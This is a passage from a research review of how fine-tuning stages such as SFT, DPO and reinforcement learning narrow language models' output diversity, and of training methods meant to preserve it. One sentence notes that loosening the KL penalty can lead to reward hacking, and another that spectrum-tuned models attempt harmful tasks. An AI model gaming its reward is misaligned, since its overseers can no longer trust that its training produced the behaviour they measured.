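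Even where merging explains the loss of variety, it still makes the model a worse predictor. If 60% of the people answering a question would say yes and 40% no, a predictor should write mostly one-sided answers in about those proportions. A model that presents both sides every time may serve the person asking better, but it predicts the people answering less accurately. Lake and colleagues recognise this trade-off and describe it as a move from variety across answers to variety within a single answer.

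Their experiment also offers some support for the view that a tuned model is a conditioned predictor. When they put three examples of good assistant answers in the base model's prompt, its answers became more alike too. The overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.23 on the disputed questions, compared with 0.36 for the chat model, and from 0.11 to 0.24 on the open-ended requests, compared with 0.34. So conditioning the unchanged base model on these examples reproduced about a third of the narrowing on the disputed questions and over half on the open-ended requests.

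### Variation within and between simulated people

A population can have the same total variety whether or not its authors differ from one another. In the weather diaries, half of all entries are "rain", but two entries from the same diary differ only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for entries from different diaries. For the model that always gives "rain" a probability of 0.5, both figures are 50%, because its simulated authors don't differ.

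*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) applies this comparison to language models. People in an earlier experiment had twice chosen the colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people by varying the prompt, for example by giving each a different race, home town and occupation, and collected two colours per word from each. Their score is based on the gap between variation within individuals and variation across the population. People scored 15.8, and no model scored close to that. Models trained on preferences generally scored lower than their counterparts without that training, by an average of about 0.5.

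This score comes as close to testing conditionability as a measure of variety can, because a person's first answer helps predict the second only if people differ. But the formula as written takes the absolute gap for each simulated person separately, so chance differences between two answers raise the score even when everyone shares one distribution. Putting unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt increased the models' diversity more than describing a person did, but there is no reason to think the resulting variation between prompts resembles the differences between people.

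The study also can't show what happens to a base model. Most of the "non-aligned" models were already instruction-tuned. Llama 2, the only base model, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of their results.

### Variety in the right places

Raising the temperature adds variety without making a model respond to context. West and Potts raised the temperature of the tuned 8B models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' random numbers were still less uniform than the base model's, and much of the added randomness went to outputs that weren't valid numbers.

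A model's outputs can vary little and still be correct predictions. Most documents that ask for the capital of France continue with "Paris". Even for a random number, the right amount of variety depends on who is supposed to be choosing it. People favour 7 and avoid repeating themselves, so a transcript of a person picking numbers should show both habits. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus acknowledges that a model's biased numbers may reflect how people choose, so janus also tried prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die. The tuned model's numbers were still heavily biased.

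Testing whether a model's variety rises and falls where human variety does is more informative. In the diary example, the right prediction has an entropy of 1 bit when the diary is unsigned and 0.72 bits when A's name is on the cover. A model that always gives "rain" a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.29 bits in both cases. Tripling its temperature raises both figures to 0.85 bits, which is closer to the right values but still doesn't vary with the cover.

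Most of the evidence on this is unfavourable to tuned models. Murthy and colleagues also used a task that asks which of two animals, or two American politicians, is more like a third. People's answers suggest that they often have different concepts of the same politician. The estimated probability that a population holds more than one concept was 0.69 for a politician and 0.43 for an animal. In the models, the probability for politicians was generally about the same as for animals or slightly lower. Murthy and colleagues suggest that developers may train models especially hard on political subjects.

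Karouzos and colleagues found that tuned models still varied more where more answers were acceptable, but over a much smaller range. Sixteen answers from a tuned model amounted to about 1.3 different ones on school mathematics problems and 2.6 on stories, compared with 6.9 on stories for the base model. For the reasoning version of Olmo, one of the largest losses of variety, 78%, was on conversations about contested values, where one would expect people to differ widely. This fits SimBench's results, in which tuning helped least on questions that divide people.

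A proper test would collect several human continuations for each of many contexts, measure their variety, and check how closely the model's variety tracks it across contexts. *NoveltyBench* already has eight human answers for each of its 100 hand-written prompts, so a small version would be easy to run on matched base and tuned models. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the model's outputs vary by the right amount in the right contexts. Its answers about a politician, for example, could vary as much as the public's opinions without matching any of them.

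## How scores change at each standard training stage

Most of the comparisons so far are between a base model and the finished assistant, so they show only the combined effect of everything the developer did in between. To find out whether SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning caused a change, a researcher needs the model's weights from after each stage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that most releases, including Llama 3, omit these intermediate checkpoints.

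The main exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which published weights after SFT, DPO and RLVR for its Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models. Nearly all the evidence below comes from these three families, and they aren't independent. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 uses all three stages of the Tülu 3 recipe. Any agreement between the families may therefore reflect this recipe rather than SFT or DPO in general.

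Subtracting one checkpoint's score from the next measures a stage's effect on whatever the earlier stages left behind, so DPO may look harmless only because SFT left it little to remove. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) deals with this by training each model along five routes: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), and SFT followed by both in either order. The studies of variety and sampling mostly follow the single order that the developer used.

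### Three lineages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, story writing and conversations about contested values. Each checkpoint generated 16 answers per prompt, and the main measure was the average embedding distance between them.

The checkpoints form three lineages that share a base model. Think models write out their reasoning before answering and Instruct models answer directly, but both lineages went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

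| Lineage | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in Think and 38% in Instruct. DPO removed a further 4% in Think and 23% in Instruct, which left the two lineages with nearly the same diversity.

The Instruct row is misleading because Instruct wasn't trained directly from the base model. Its developers started from the Think SFT checkpoint and gave it a second round of SFT on different data, which raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The "38% loss" is therefore the net result of a 62% loss in the first round and a partial recovery in the second.

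Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whereas the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. This is plausible, but the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added function-calling examples. The effect also reversed on two of the 15 tasks, where Instruct was less varied than Think after SFT. Training the base model directly on the Instruct data would be a cleaner test.

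They attribute DPO's smaller effect on Think to how little diversity Think had left to lose. When the preferred and rejected responses both resemble what the model already writes, DPO has little reason to change it. A lower starting point alone doesn't explain the difference, since DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity and more than a third of Instruct's. The two lineages also used different preference data.

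The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless when applied directly to a base model, because most of these runs hardly changed what the model could do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% of first answers right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One coding variant did improve substantially. Its success rate on a set of short programs rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, while its answers as a whole stayed as varied as before. Its correct programs seemed less varied than the base model's, with an average distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12, but the base model wrote too few correct programs for a reliable comparison.

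### Hidden reasoning and removed errors

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether a Think model gives similar answers because its reasoning always reaches the same conclusion. They started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss is in the weights and not in the format.

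Their own figures support this for 12 of the 15 tasks, where the final Think model's average embedding distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. On the other three tasks, all summarisation, the distance rose when reasoning was suppressed. It doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and rose considerably on both sets of news articles. The summaries also got much worse. On one of the news sets, a judging model preferred them to the reference summaries 50% of the time, down from 98%. Suppressing the reasoning therefore restores some variety in summaries, but possibly only because it lowers their quality.

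Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers to separate genuine narrowing from the removal of errors. Genuine narrowing accounted for most of the lost diversity on the instruction-following test and 57% to 64% of it on mathematics. On short programming problems, most of the loss came from removing errors, and on a second programming test genuine narrowing accounted for less than 10%. Narrowing also makes it less useful to sample several answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but hardly helped Think, whose 16 answers were nearly always the same.

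When a model stops giving wrong answers, it improves for users, but whether it predicts text better depends on the context. If the prompt looks like a pupil's homework and a tenth of pupils get the sum wrong, a model that always gets it right predicts the homework badly.

### Sampling from stated distributions

Jang and colleagues ran their sampling test, in which a model must give each answer with a specified probability, on each checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B. The average TVD from five target distributions was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. A completely collapsed model, which always gives the most likely answer, would score 0.54 on these targets, so post-training moved OLMo 2 about two thirds of the way from its base score to that level.

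The last step is only 0.031 and could be due to chance, since the difference between two such averages has a standard error of up to about 0.02 with 200 answers per target. A repeat with another random seed produced the same ordering, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

A long stretch of further training doesn't by itself worsen the score. Jang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers made by continuing to pre-train a Qwen base model on trillions more tokens, with an emphasis on code. It scored 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540, which is complete collapse. The next-token objective isn't the cause either, since continued pre-training and SFT both use it. They differ in the text the model learns to predict.

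Post-training can also make a model less conditionable without RLHF. Mistral 7B's developers say they trained the instruction-tuned version with SFT and no RLHF, yet its average distance was 0.45, up from 0.20 for the base model.

Another experiment varied the size of the tuning update. Jang and colleagues took the difference between the tuned and base weights and added a fraction α of it to the base model:

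θ(α) = θ_base + α (θ_tuned − θ_base).

At α = 0 this is the base model, at α = 1 it is the released tuned model, and at α = 1.25 it is an exaggerated version of the tuned model.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to instruction-tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

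The distance rises steadily, apart from a flat start for OLMo 2. Dierking and colleagues found a similar pattern with one-sided training, where steerability mostly fell as training pressure rose. An SFT update scaled up by a quarter does about as much damage (0.410) as real SFT followed by DPO (0.411). That may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that the size of the change to a model matters as much as the training method.

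The experiment also helps with a weakness in the stage comparison, which gave base models three worked examples but tuned models an ordinary chat prompt. This experiment gave every version the examples. OLMo 2's score after SFT barely changed, from 0.321 to 0.317. The instruction-tuned Qwen improved from 0.540 to 0.459, so the chat format accounts for roughly a quarter of its gap from the base model.

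### Whether reinforcement learning adds to the damage

Both studies find that SFT does harm before any preference training or reinforcement learning. They differ on the final stage, RLVR, which made OLMo 2 a slightly worse sampler, but restored 4% of base diversity in Olmo 3 Think and removed 5% in Olmo 3 Instruct.

OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are different models with different training data, so the disagreement could be real. But the result also depends on the measure, as Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) show in *I've Seen How This Goes* with the same OLMo 2 checkpoints that Jang and colleagues used. They feed ten answers to a separate base model, one after another, and record how hard the last one still is to predict. If the answers are repetitive, the base model can predict most of the tenth from the other nine. They also multiply by a term for how plausible each answer is by itself, so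 that gibberish doesn't score well.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) uses a simpler measure. He asked for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" and calculated the entropy of 20 answers from each checkpoint. The table shows these results beside those from the sampling test. Higher values are worse in the first row and indicate more variety in the others.

| Measure and model | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
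|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVD from stated distributions, OLMo 2 7B | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Surprise left in the tenth answer, weighted by plausibility, OLMo 2 7B | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| Entropy of one-word answers in bits, Olmo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Same, Olmo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Same, Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

The top two rows describe identical weights, so differences in training can't explain why their results differ. In the sampling test, SFT accounts for 41% of the total change and RLVR for 15%. By Khoriaty and colleagues' measure, SFT accounts for about three quarters and RLVR for under 3%. Each stage's share of the change therefore depends partly on what the researcher asks the model to do.

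Some of SFT's large share is probably an artefact. Khoriaty and colleagues and Parikh gave their base models no worked examples. Without examples, a base model often drifts off topic or doesn't answer at all, which counts as variety, so the change from base to SFT partly reflects the model learning to answer the question. But a base model given examples copies their layout as well as their content, so *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) prompts each base model with two versions of the same three examples, one with lists and bold type and one without. Changes between later stages are easier to trust because every tuned checkpoint gets the same kind of prompt.

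Temperature may also matter. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, while Jang and colleagues sampled at 1.0. The lower temperature further narrows the outputs of an already narrow model, which leaves less variety for later stages to remove. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the Olmo 3 base model's embedding distance from 0.32 to 0.37, too little to explain a 62% loss, but Karouzos and colleagues didn't repeat the check on the tuned checkpoints.

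Whether SFT or DPO narrows a model's output more can vary between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measures the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens a model effectively chooses among at each step. On a story-writing task, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% in OLMo 2 7B and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, the reductions were 14.9% for SFT and 25.6% for DPO. An earlier workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of whole outputs differently.

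On this evidence, SFT and DPO cause most of the decline in these model families, in proportions that vary with the model and the measure. RLVR usually changes little on average, but it can have a large effect on the tasks it rewards. On GSM8K, DPO increased Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base amount, and RLVR then removed 37%.

### Training data or the base model's own preferences

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, doubt that broader data would prevent the loss at SFT. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, at two sizes each. After SFT, the answers to most questions already had an average embedding similarity above 0.7, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. They suspect that SFT exposes a preference the base model already had.

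In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on topics absent from the test. The model still repeated certain images for most of the test topics, such as comparing time to a river. In further runs, they added one metaphor for each test topic. When the added metaphor matched the model's most common image, that image made up 48% to 92% of answers, but the model didn't use odd ones, such as comparing time to a sandwich.

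Parikh's results are mostly similar. He listed about six popular answers for each category and measured the probabilities the models gave them. In 56% to 68% of categories, the base models already gave the highest probability to the answer that was most popular among 105 language models, compared with 17% by chance. SFT didn't raise that share, but in the 32B model it did concentrate more probability on that answer.

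This isn't a strong argument against the data explanation. Fortier and colleagues found that five to seven copies of the odd metaphor were enough to teach it, and two teacher models writing 2.3 million examples will repeat their habits far more often than that. SFT can also introduce a new favourite answer. When asked to pick any word, the 32B base model never gave "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but after SFT it was the most common choice, at 14%. DPO then cut its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. These results suggest that the base model's preferences often determine which answer becomes the most common, and that the data affect how large its share becomes.

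### With and without a KL penalty

The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 had no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this let Think again produce kinds of answer that SFT and DPO had suppressed. The Tülu 3 recipe, which OLMo 2 followed, does include a penalty. This difference may explain why RLVR restored some variety in Olmo 3 but made sampling worse in the other family.

In a staged recipe, however, the penalty normally keeps the model close to the checkpoint that entered the stage rather than to the base model. If SFT and DPO have already narrowed that checkpoint, the penalty helps keep the model narrow. Removing it could therefore help a model that has already collapsed, but hurt one whose outputs are still varied.

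The penalty can't explain the difference within Olmo 3, because Instruct also had no penalty and still lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to where each lineage started, with Think already at its minimum diversity and Instruct still able to lose more. But the two started at 34% and 39% of base diversity, a small gap to support that explanation. The comparison with OLMo 2 is even weaker evidence, because the base model, the data and the measure all changed along with the penalty. Running RLVR twice from the same DPO checkpoint, once with the penalty and once without it, would isolate its effect.

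### Context, perplexity and opinion

None of these measures shows directly whether a stage makes a model less responsive to its context, but an experiment in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) comes closer. It prompted OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 checkpoints to make 15 random choices, such as rolling a die or picking a digit, each introduced in 100 ways. One introduction was playful ("drum roll... your lucky number is:") and another was formal ("According to my calculations, the number is").

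The base models' distributions varied widely with the wording. After SFT, nearly all 100 wordings produced the same distribution. It resembled one that the base model had given for a particular wording, though a fairly close match isn't surprising with 100 base distributions to choose from. The loss of sensitivity to wording is more striking. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on that distribution's main options. Whether the lost sensitivity makes the models worse predictors depends on how people would continue each introduction, which Samanta and colleagues didn't measure. For example, the style of prose shouldn't affect the distribution for a fair die, but it probably should affect the one for a "lucky number".

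SFT can also improve a model's use of context. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests whether models can recall information from the prompt. OLMo 2 7B failed 194 of 400 times as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO, and 48 after RLVR. In a version of Olmo 3 trained to write code by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. This is almost the reverse of the diversity results, where SFT reduced diversity the most and RL-Zero the least. However, retrieving a stated fact has one right answer, so it tests a different use of context from shifting a whole distribution.

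The perplexity evidence is coarser because Tjuatja and Neubig compared the OLMo 2 base model with its DPO checkpoint, so the rise of about three points covers SFT and DPO together. The DPO model predicted set phrases such as "have a word with" better than the base model did, but it predicted some individual names worse. For opinions, *Spectrum Tuning* and SimBench compare base models with finished assistants, so they can't separate the stages either. Both gaps would take little work to fill. The four OLMo 2 checkpoints are public and have closely matched tokenizers, so a researcher could score the same recent text and survey questions with each one, fitting a temperature at every stage to separate overconfidence from lost knowledge.

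## Training methods meant to keep a model conditionable

SFT narrows a model even though it uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, so one possible remedy is to keep the loss and change the data. *Spectrum Tuning* does this by training on tasks that have no single correct answer.

### How Spectrum Tuning works

Each training sequence comes from one source, such as a survey respondent, a viewer rating films or a biased coin. A program builds and uses it in four steps:

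1. It takes a description of the task and a set of outputs from the source. Where an output needs an input, such as the survey question, it takes that too.
2. It shuffles the outputs.
3. It writes out the description, then each input and output in turn, with an end marker after every output. In a fifth of sequences it leaves out the description.
4. The model predicts the sequence, but only the outputs and their end markers count towards the cross-entropy loss. If the description is missing, the first output doesn't count either, because nothing in the context shows what to expect.

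The model sees each sequence only once, which discourages it from memorising particular outputs.

Suppose the sequences are weather diaries, half by each of two authors, and the description says only "entries from one person's weather diary". The first output is "rain" in half the sequences, so the loss is lowest when the model gives "rain" a probability of 0.5. At 0.95, the average loss is 2.2 bits instead of 1. The first output therefore teaches coverage, which means spreading probability over everything that fits the description. When the first entry is "rain", the second is also "rain" in 68% of sequences, so the loss is lowest when the model raises the probability of "rain" to 0.68. Later outputs therefore teach the model to update on earlier ones, although no one tells it how many authors there are.

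Shuffling matters most for lists. One task is to name random countries in Asia, and each sequence lists them in a new order. Every country is equally likely to come first, so the model learns to choose uniformly. A base model's choice, by contrast, depends heavily on how often each country appears in its training text.

The researchers trained the base versions of the same Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on about 38,800 sequences. Training took 16 to 30 hours on four GPUs. The test tasks came from separate data sources.

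### Results and costs

The spectrum-tuned models were mostly level with their base models on steerability by example. Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks was level in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2. Loss on free text was level in 28 of 33, better in 4 and worse in 1.

Spectrum Tuning gave a lower multiple-choice loss in 14 of 15 comparisons, but a lower loss doesn't always mean that the model learned more from the examples. On the flight choices, the tuned models' losses were 1.08 to 1.12, almost exactly what a uniform guess among three flights would score. Llama's accuracy on this task fell from 42.0% to 33.4%, which is chance. Its loss improved because it stopped giving high probability to wrong answers, or stopped giving probability to things that weren't flights. The gain on the number game is more convincing, because accuracy rose from 64.3% to 70.2% for Gemma and from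 62.5% to 69.1% for Llama. The spectrum-tuned models also had the lowest calibration error of the three versions in 9 of 15 comparisons.

Spectrum Tuning matched a population's answers better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. The largest gains were on draws from an urn, where Llama's Jensen-Shannon divergence fell from 0.124 to 0.032, which is unsurprising because the training data included simulated coin flips and card draws. On GlobalOpinionQA, the divergence fell less, from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama, and Qwen didn't improve. The spectrum-tuned models also put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, so they give far fewer invalid answers than base models do.

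The largest improvement was in the variety of outputs. Given only a description of the task, the spectrum-tuned Gemma had a yield of 40.5 distinct valid outputs in 100 samples, compared with 6.2 for the better of its base and instruction-tuned versions. The corresponding figures were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama. When the prompt also included three examples, the spectrum-tuned models' average yield was 49.2, only a little above the base models' 44.2. Much of the benefit therefore comes from being able to do the task without examples. On open-ended chat prompts, where people judged the outputs, the spectrum-tuned Gemma had a higher yield than both other versions on one set and about the same yield as the base model on another. Many prompts in the second set had requirements such as "in five words", which the spectrum-tuned model often failed to meet.

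Spectrum Tuning produces a poor assistant. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat replies, Gemma scored 5.9 after Spectrum Tuning and 53.8 after Google's instruction tuning. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the spectrum-tuned version scored 0.41, about half the instruction-tuned version's score. The spectrum-tuned models were about as capable as their base models on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. They attempt any task given in the description, even a harmful one. The results may not hold for models with more than 14 billion parameters.

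Spectrum Tuning also trains the model on assumptions that ordinary documents violate. In its training data, outputs can come in any order and all come from the same unchanging process, whereas each paragraph of a newspaper article depends on the ones before it. Better results on tasks in the training format don't show that the model still predicts newspaper articles as well as before.

### Centaur

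Centaur, the Llama model tuned on psychological experiments, applies a similar idea to a narrower kind of data. Its training text records what each participant saw and did. *Spectrum Tuning* notes that Centaur's loss also covers only the tokens of interest, in this case the participant's responses.

This objective should preserve disagreement because Centaur learns how often people gave each response, not which response was better. Suppose 60% of participants in the same situation press the left key and 40% press the right one. The average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6, and it rises to 1.85 at a probability of 0.99. SFT with one approved response per prompt would instead push the probability of that response towards 1.

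Centaur's SimBench scores rose with human disagreement, which fits this explanation, but no experiment has isolated the cause. A good test would be to train one copy of the model on every participant's response and another on only the majority response to each question, then compare them where people disagree. Centaur's training data also consists mainly of choices from short lists of options, so it gives little evidence of how well the method would preserve a model's ability to predict longer text.

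### Adjusting the reward

Developers who want a capable assistant will probably keep using reinforcement learning, so other researchers have changed the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which starts from the formula for the optimum, p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(β r(y)). They choose a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the one that the base model finds most probable becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then gets the reward

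r̄(y) = r(z) + (1/β) [log p₀(z) − log p₀(y)],

and answers below the threshold keep their old reward. Substituting r̄ into the optimum cancels p₀(y) and leaves p₀(z) exp(β r(z)), which is the same for every good answer. Suppose the base model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, both have a reward of 1, and β is 10. The rarer answer gets a bonus of log(15)/10, or 0.27, which is just enough to make the two equally likely.

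The main experiments measured variety and reward. In one, a small Qwen model had to pick 1 or 2 at random and got full reward for either. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Many MARA runs came close to an even split. In another experiment, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained with a chat reward model. It gave an average of 4.0 distinct answers per prompt before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after two standard methods, and 4.1 or 4.6 after MARA, depending on the form of the KL penalty. With standard errors of about 0.25, only the 4.6 suggests a real gain. Embedding diversity fell under every method, including MARA. On quality, measured by a separate reward model, MARA scored 1.45 and 1.60, while the standard methods scored about 1.3.

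MARA's target distribution is wrong for a predictor, though, because it removes the differences in how often people give each good answer. A developer who wanted to keep those differences could give every answer above the threshold the same reward, without adding a bonus, so that small differences in reward no longer mattered. Training might still miss the optimum, as the ordinary runs in the number experiment may have done.

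Inverse probability scaling, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, addresses a different part of the process. In ordinary training, a common outcome appears in more samples and so gets more reinforcement in total, which makes it more common still. The method divides each sample's reward by that outcome's share of the current group of samples. Suppose 12 of 16 samples reach outcome A, 4 reach outcome B, and both have a reward of 1. Each A then gets 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B gets 1/0.25, or 4. Both outcomes receive 16 in total. In an idealised model of training, the probabilities settle at

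p(o) = r(o) / Σₖ r(k).

Rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 therefore give a split of about 53 to 47, whereas a high β would cause near-total collapse.

The tests again measured coverage. On HypoSpace, a benchmark where many hypotheses fit the same data, inverse probability scaling recovered 44% of the valid causal graphs, compared with 16% for ordinary training. The figures were 90% and 32% for valid three-dimensional structures, and 61% and 10% for valid genetic programs.

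Without a KL penalty, the base model's probabilities don't appear in the formula, so the result reflects human frequencies only if the reward does. A developer could, for example, set the reward for each survey answer to the share of people who chose it, but the paper doesn't try this. The method also works only if outcomes recur. If all 16 samples are differently worded essays, each has a share of 1/16, so every reward is multiplied by the same factor and the method has no effect unless someone first sorts the essays into types. Even when the method varies the outcomes, it may not vary how the model reaches them. In a grid experiment, the model reached both goals about equally often but used only a few of the paths to each.

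GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on the same two molecule-design rewards, but the baselines differ too much to compare the two studies' results directly. On one task, the standard method found 5,433 molecules above the lower threshold in their study and only one in the other.

Newer work often changes the KL penalty itself. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected alternatives to the usual reverse KL, KL(p ‖ p₀). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame collapse on the reverse KL and propose a method called distribution-matching policy optimization. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, showing that either direction of the KL can have a varied or a collapsed optimum, depending mostly on the rewards and the strength of the penalty. Both sides may be partly right, because the direction matters more when a network can't represent the optimum, as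 in Dymetman's three-token example. *SAGE* (2026) notes that loosening the penalty can help a model solve more problems when it has several attempts, but often makes training unstable, which leads to reward hacking or worse first attempts.

### Setting the mix of perspectives

Dierking and colleagues let the developer decide how often each perspective should appear when the prompt asks for none. Let P(s) be the share of the model's responses that express perspective s, and q(s) the target share. They add a second penalty to the usual objective:

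E_p[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(p ‖ p₀) − (1/η) KL(P ‖ q).

A smaller η holds the model closer to the target. If P_RL(s) is the share under the ordinary reward optimum, the new optimum has

P*(s) ∝ P_RL(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α, where α = β / (β + η).

Suppose reward training would produce a 99/1 split and the target is 50/50. At α = 0.5 the result is 91/9, and at α = 0.9 it is 61/39. The formula also limits how much a large β can skew the split. If the base model is evenly divided between two perspectives and one always earns 0.1 more reward, the usual optimum at β = 1000 almost eliminates the lower-reward perspective, while with η = 10 the split is about 73/27.

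The penalty leaves the relative probabilities of responses within each perspective the same as under the ordinary optimum. At a high β, a model could therefore satisfy the target with two stock essays, one for each side.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to pick out the prompts that involve the chosen dimension and another to rate the stance of each response. Training penalises the gap between the target and these ratings pooled over all relevant prompts. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the topics and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues argue that a pooled target may be more natural for an assistant. It is too weak for a predictor, because people disagree within each topic.

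They tested the method in two preliminary runs on an SFT-trained Llama 3 model. In both, the model's default stance on one dimension moved closer to its target while reward training pushed its stance on another towards one pole. They measured only default stances, not whether the method preserves steerability. They suggest combining the method with the recognition training that restored steerability in their other experiment.

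### Tandem models

A developer can also leave the base model unchanged. In the tandem models of Kang and colleagues, the base model writes several possible replies and a tuned model chooses one, without rewriting it. The tuned model is meant to filter out the base model's typical mistakes, such as replies that drift off topic or no longer fit what the simulated person wanted.

On Reddit and the two chatbot corpora, the tandem's MAUVE scores nearly matched those of base models, and its replies on Reddit were nearly as varied. In restaurant and hotel bookings, its sequences of dialogue acts were closer to people's than those of base models were. Its Jensen-Shannon distance from people was 0.088 for single turns, compared with 0.175 to 0.181 for base models above 10 billion parameters, and 0.280 for three turns, compared with 0.325 to 0.331.

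The base model's weights don't change, but the distribution of replies does. Suppose 60% of the base model's replies are blunt and 40% are polite. If the tuned model chooses from eight candidates and picks a polite one whenever there is one, the final reply is polite 98% of the time. A tuned model that strongly favors one style can therefore collapse the output as thoroughly as reward training does. If it only rejects off-topic replies and picks randomly from the rest, blunt and polite replies keep their proportions.

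Kang and colleagues are exploring a subtler version for simulating people who know less than the model. The tuned model would estimate how likely someone with a given background is to know a fact, then use that probability as the chance of accepting a reply that uses the fact. This would make selection part of the prediction, if the model's estimates are good.

Tandem models need access to a base model, which many developers don't release, and they cost several times as much to run. Their advantage over the training methods is that anyone who needs calibrated probabilities can still take them from the base model and use the tuned model only for finished text.

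### Methods against measures

None of the methods has results on every measure. In the table, "base" means the base model and "standard" means ordinary reward training.

| Measure | Spectrum Tuning | Centaur | MARA | Inverse probability scaling | Stance matching | Tandem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on human responses | Mostly level with base on free text | Better than base on new experiments | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
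| Population opinion | Better than base in 10 of 21, worse in 1 | Better than base on SimBench | Untested | Untested | Nearer a chosen target, not compared with people | Untested |
| Sampling against describing | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Updating on examples | Mostly level with base | Not tested separately | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Adopting a stated perspective | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
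| Author, date and genre | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Variety | Zero-shot yield of 36.7, base 5.8 | Untested | Slightly above standard in chat | Far above standard on HypoSpace | Untested | Near base |
| Resemblance to human dialogue | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Near base on MAUVE, better on dialogue acts |

Centaur leads on predicting people's choices in experiments. Spectrum Tuning leads on updating, though no other method was tested on it, and has the best evidence on population opinion because its comparisons with base models use the same readout. Tandem models lead on dialogue. For variety, Spectrum Tuning is the best choice when a description defines the valid outputs, and inverse probability scaling is the best choice when a program can check them. However, none of these studies ran both on the same task. The reward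 adjustments have no results on predicting people.

None of these methods has the best results on stated perspectives or on author, date and genre. Spectrum Tuning would be easy to test on author, date and genre by shuffling the labels, because its models already take a description of the source before the text.

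## Whether the measures agree

Anyone who chooses a model or training method for its score on one measure assumes that the other measures would favour it too. This means assuming both that tuned models score below their base models on nearly every measure and that the measures rank tuned models in the same order. Broad evidence supports the first assumption, but few studies have compared rankings, and their results are mixed.

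### Tuned models against their base models

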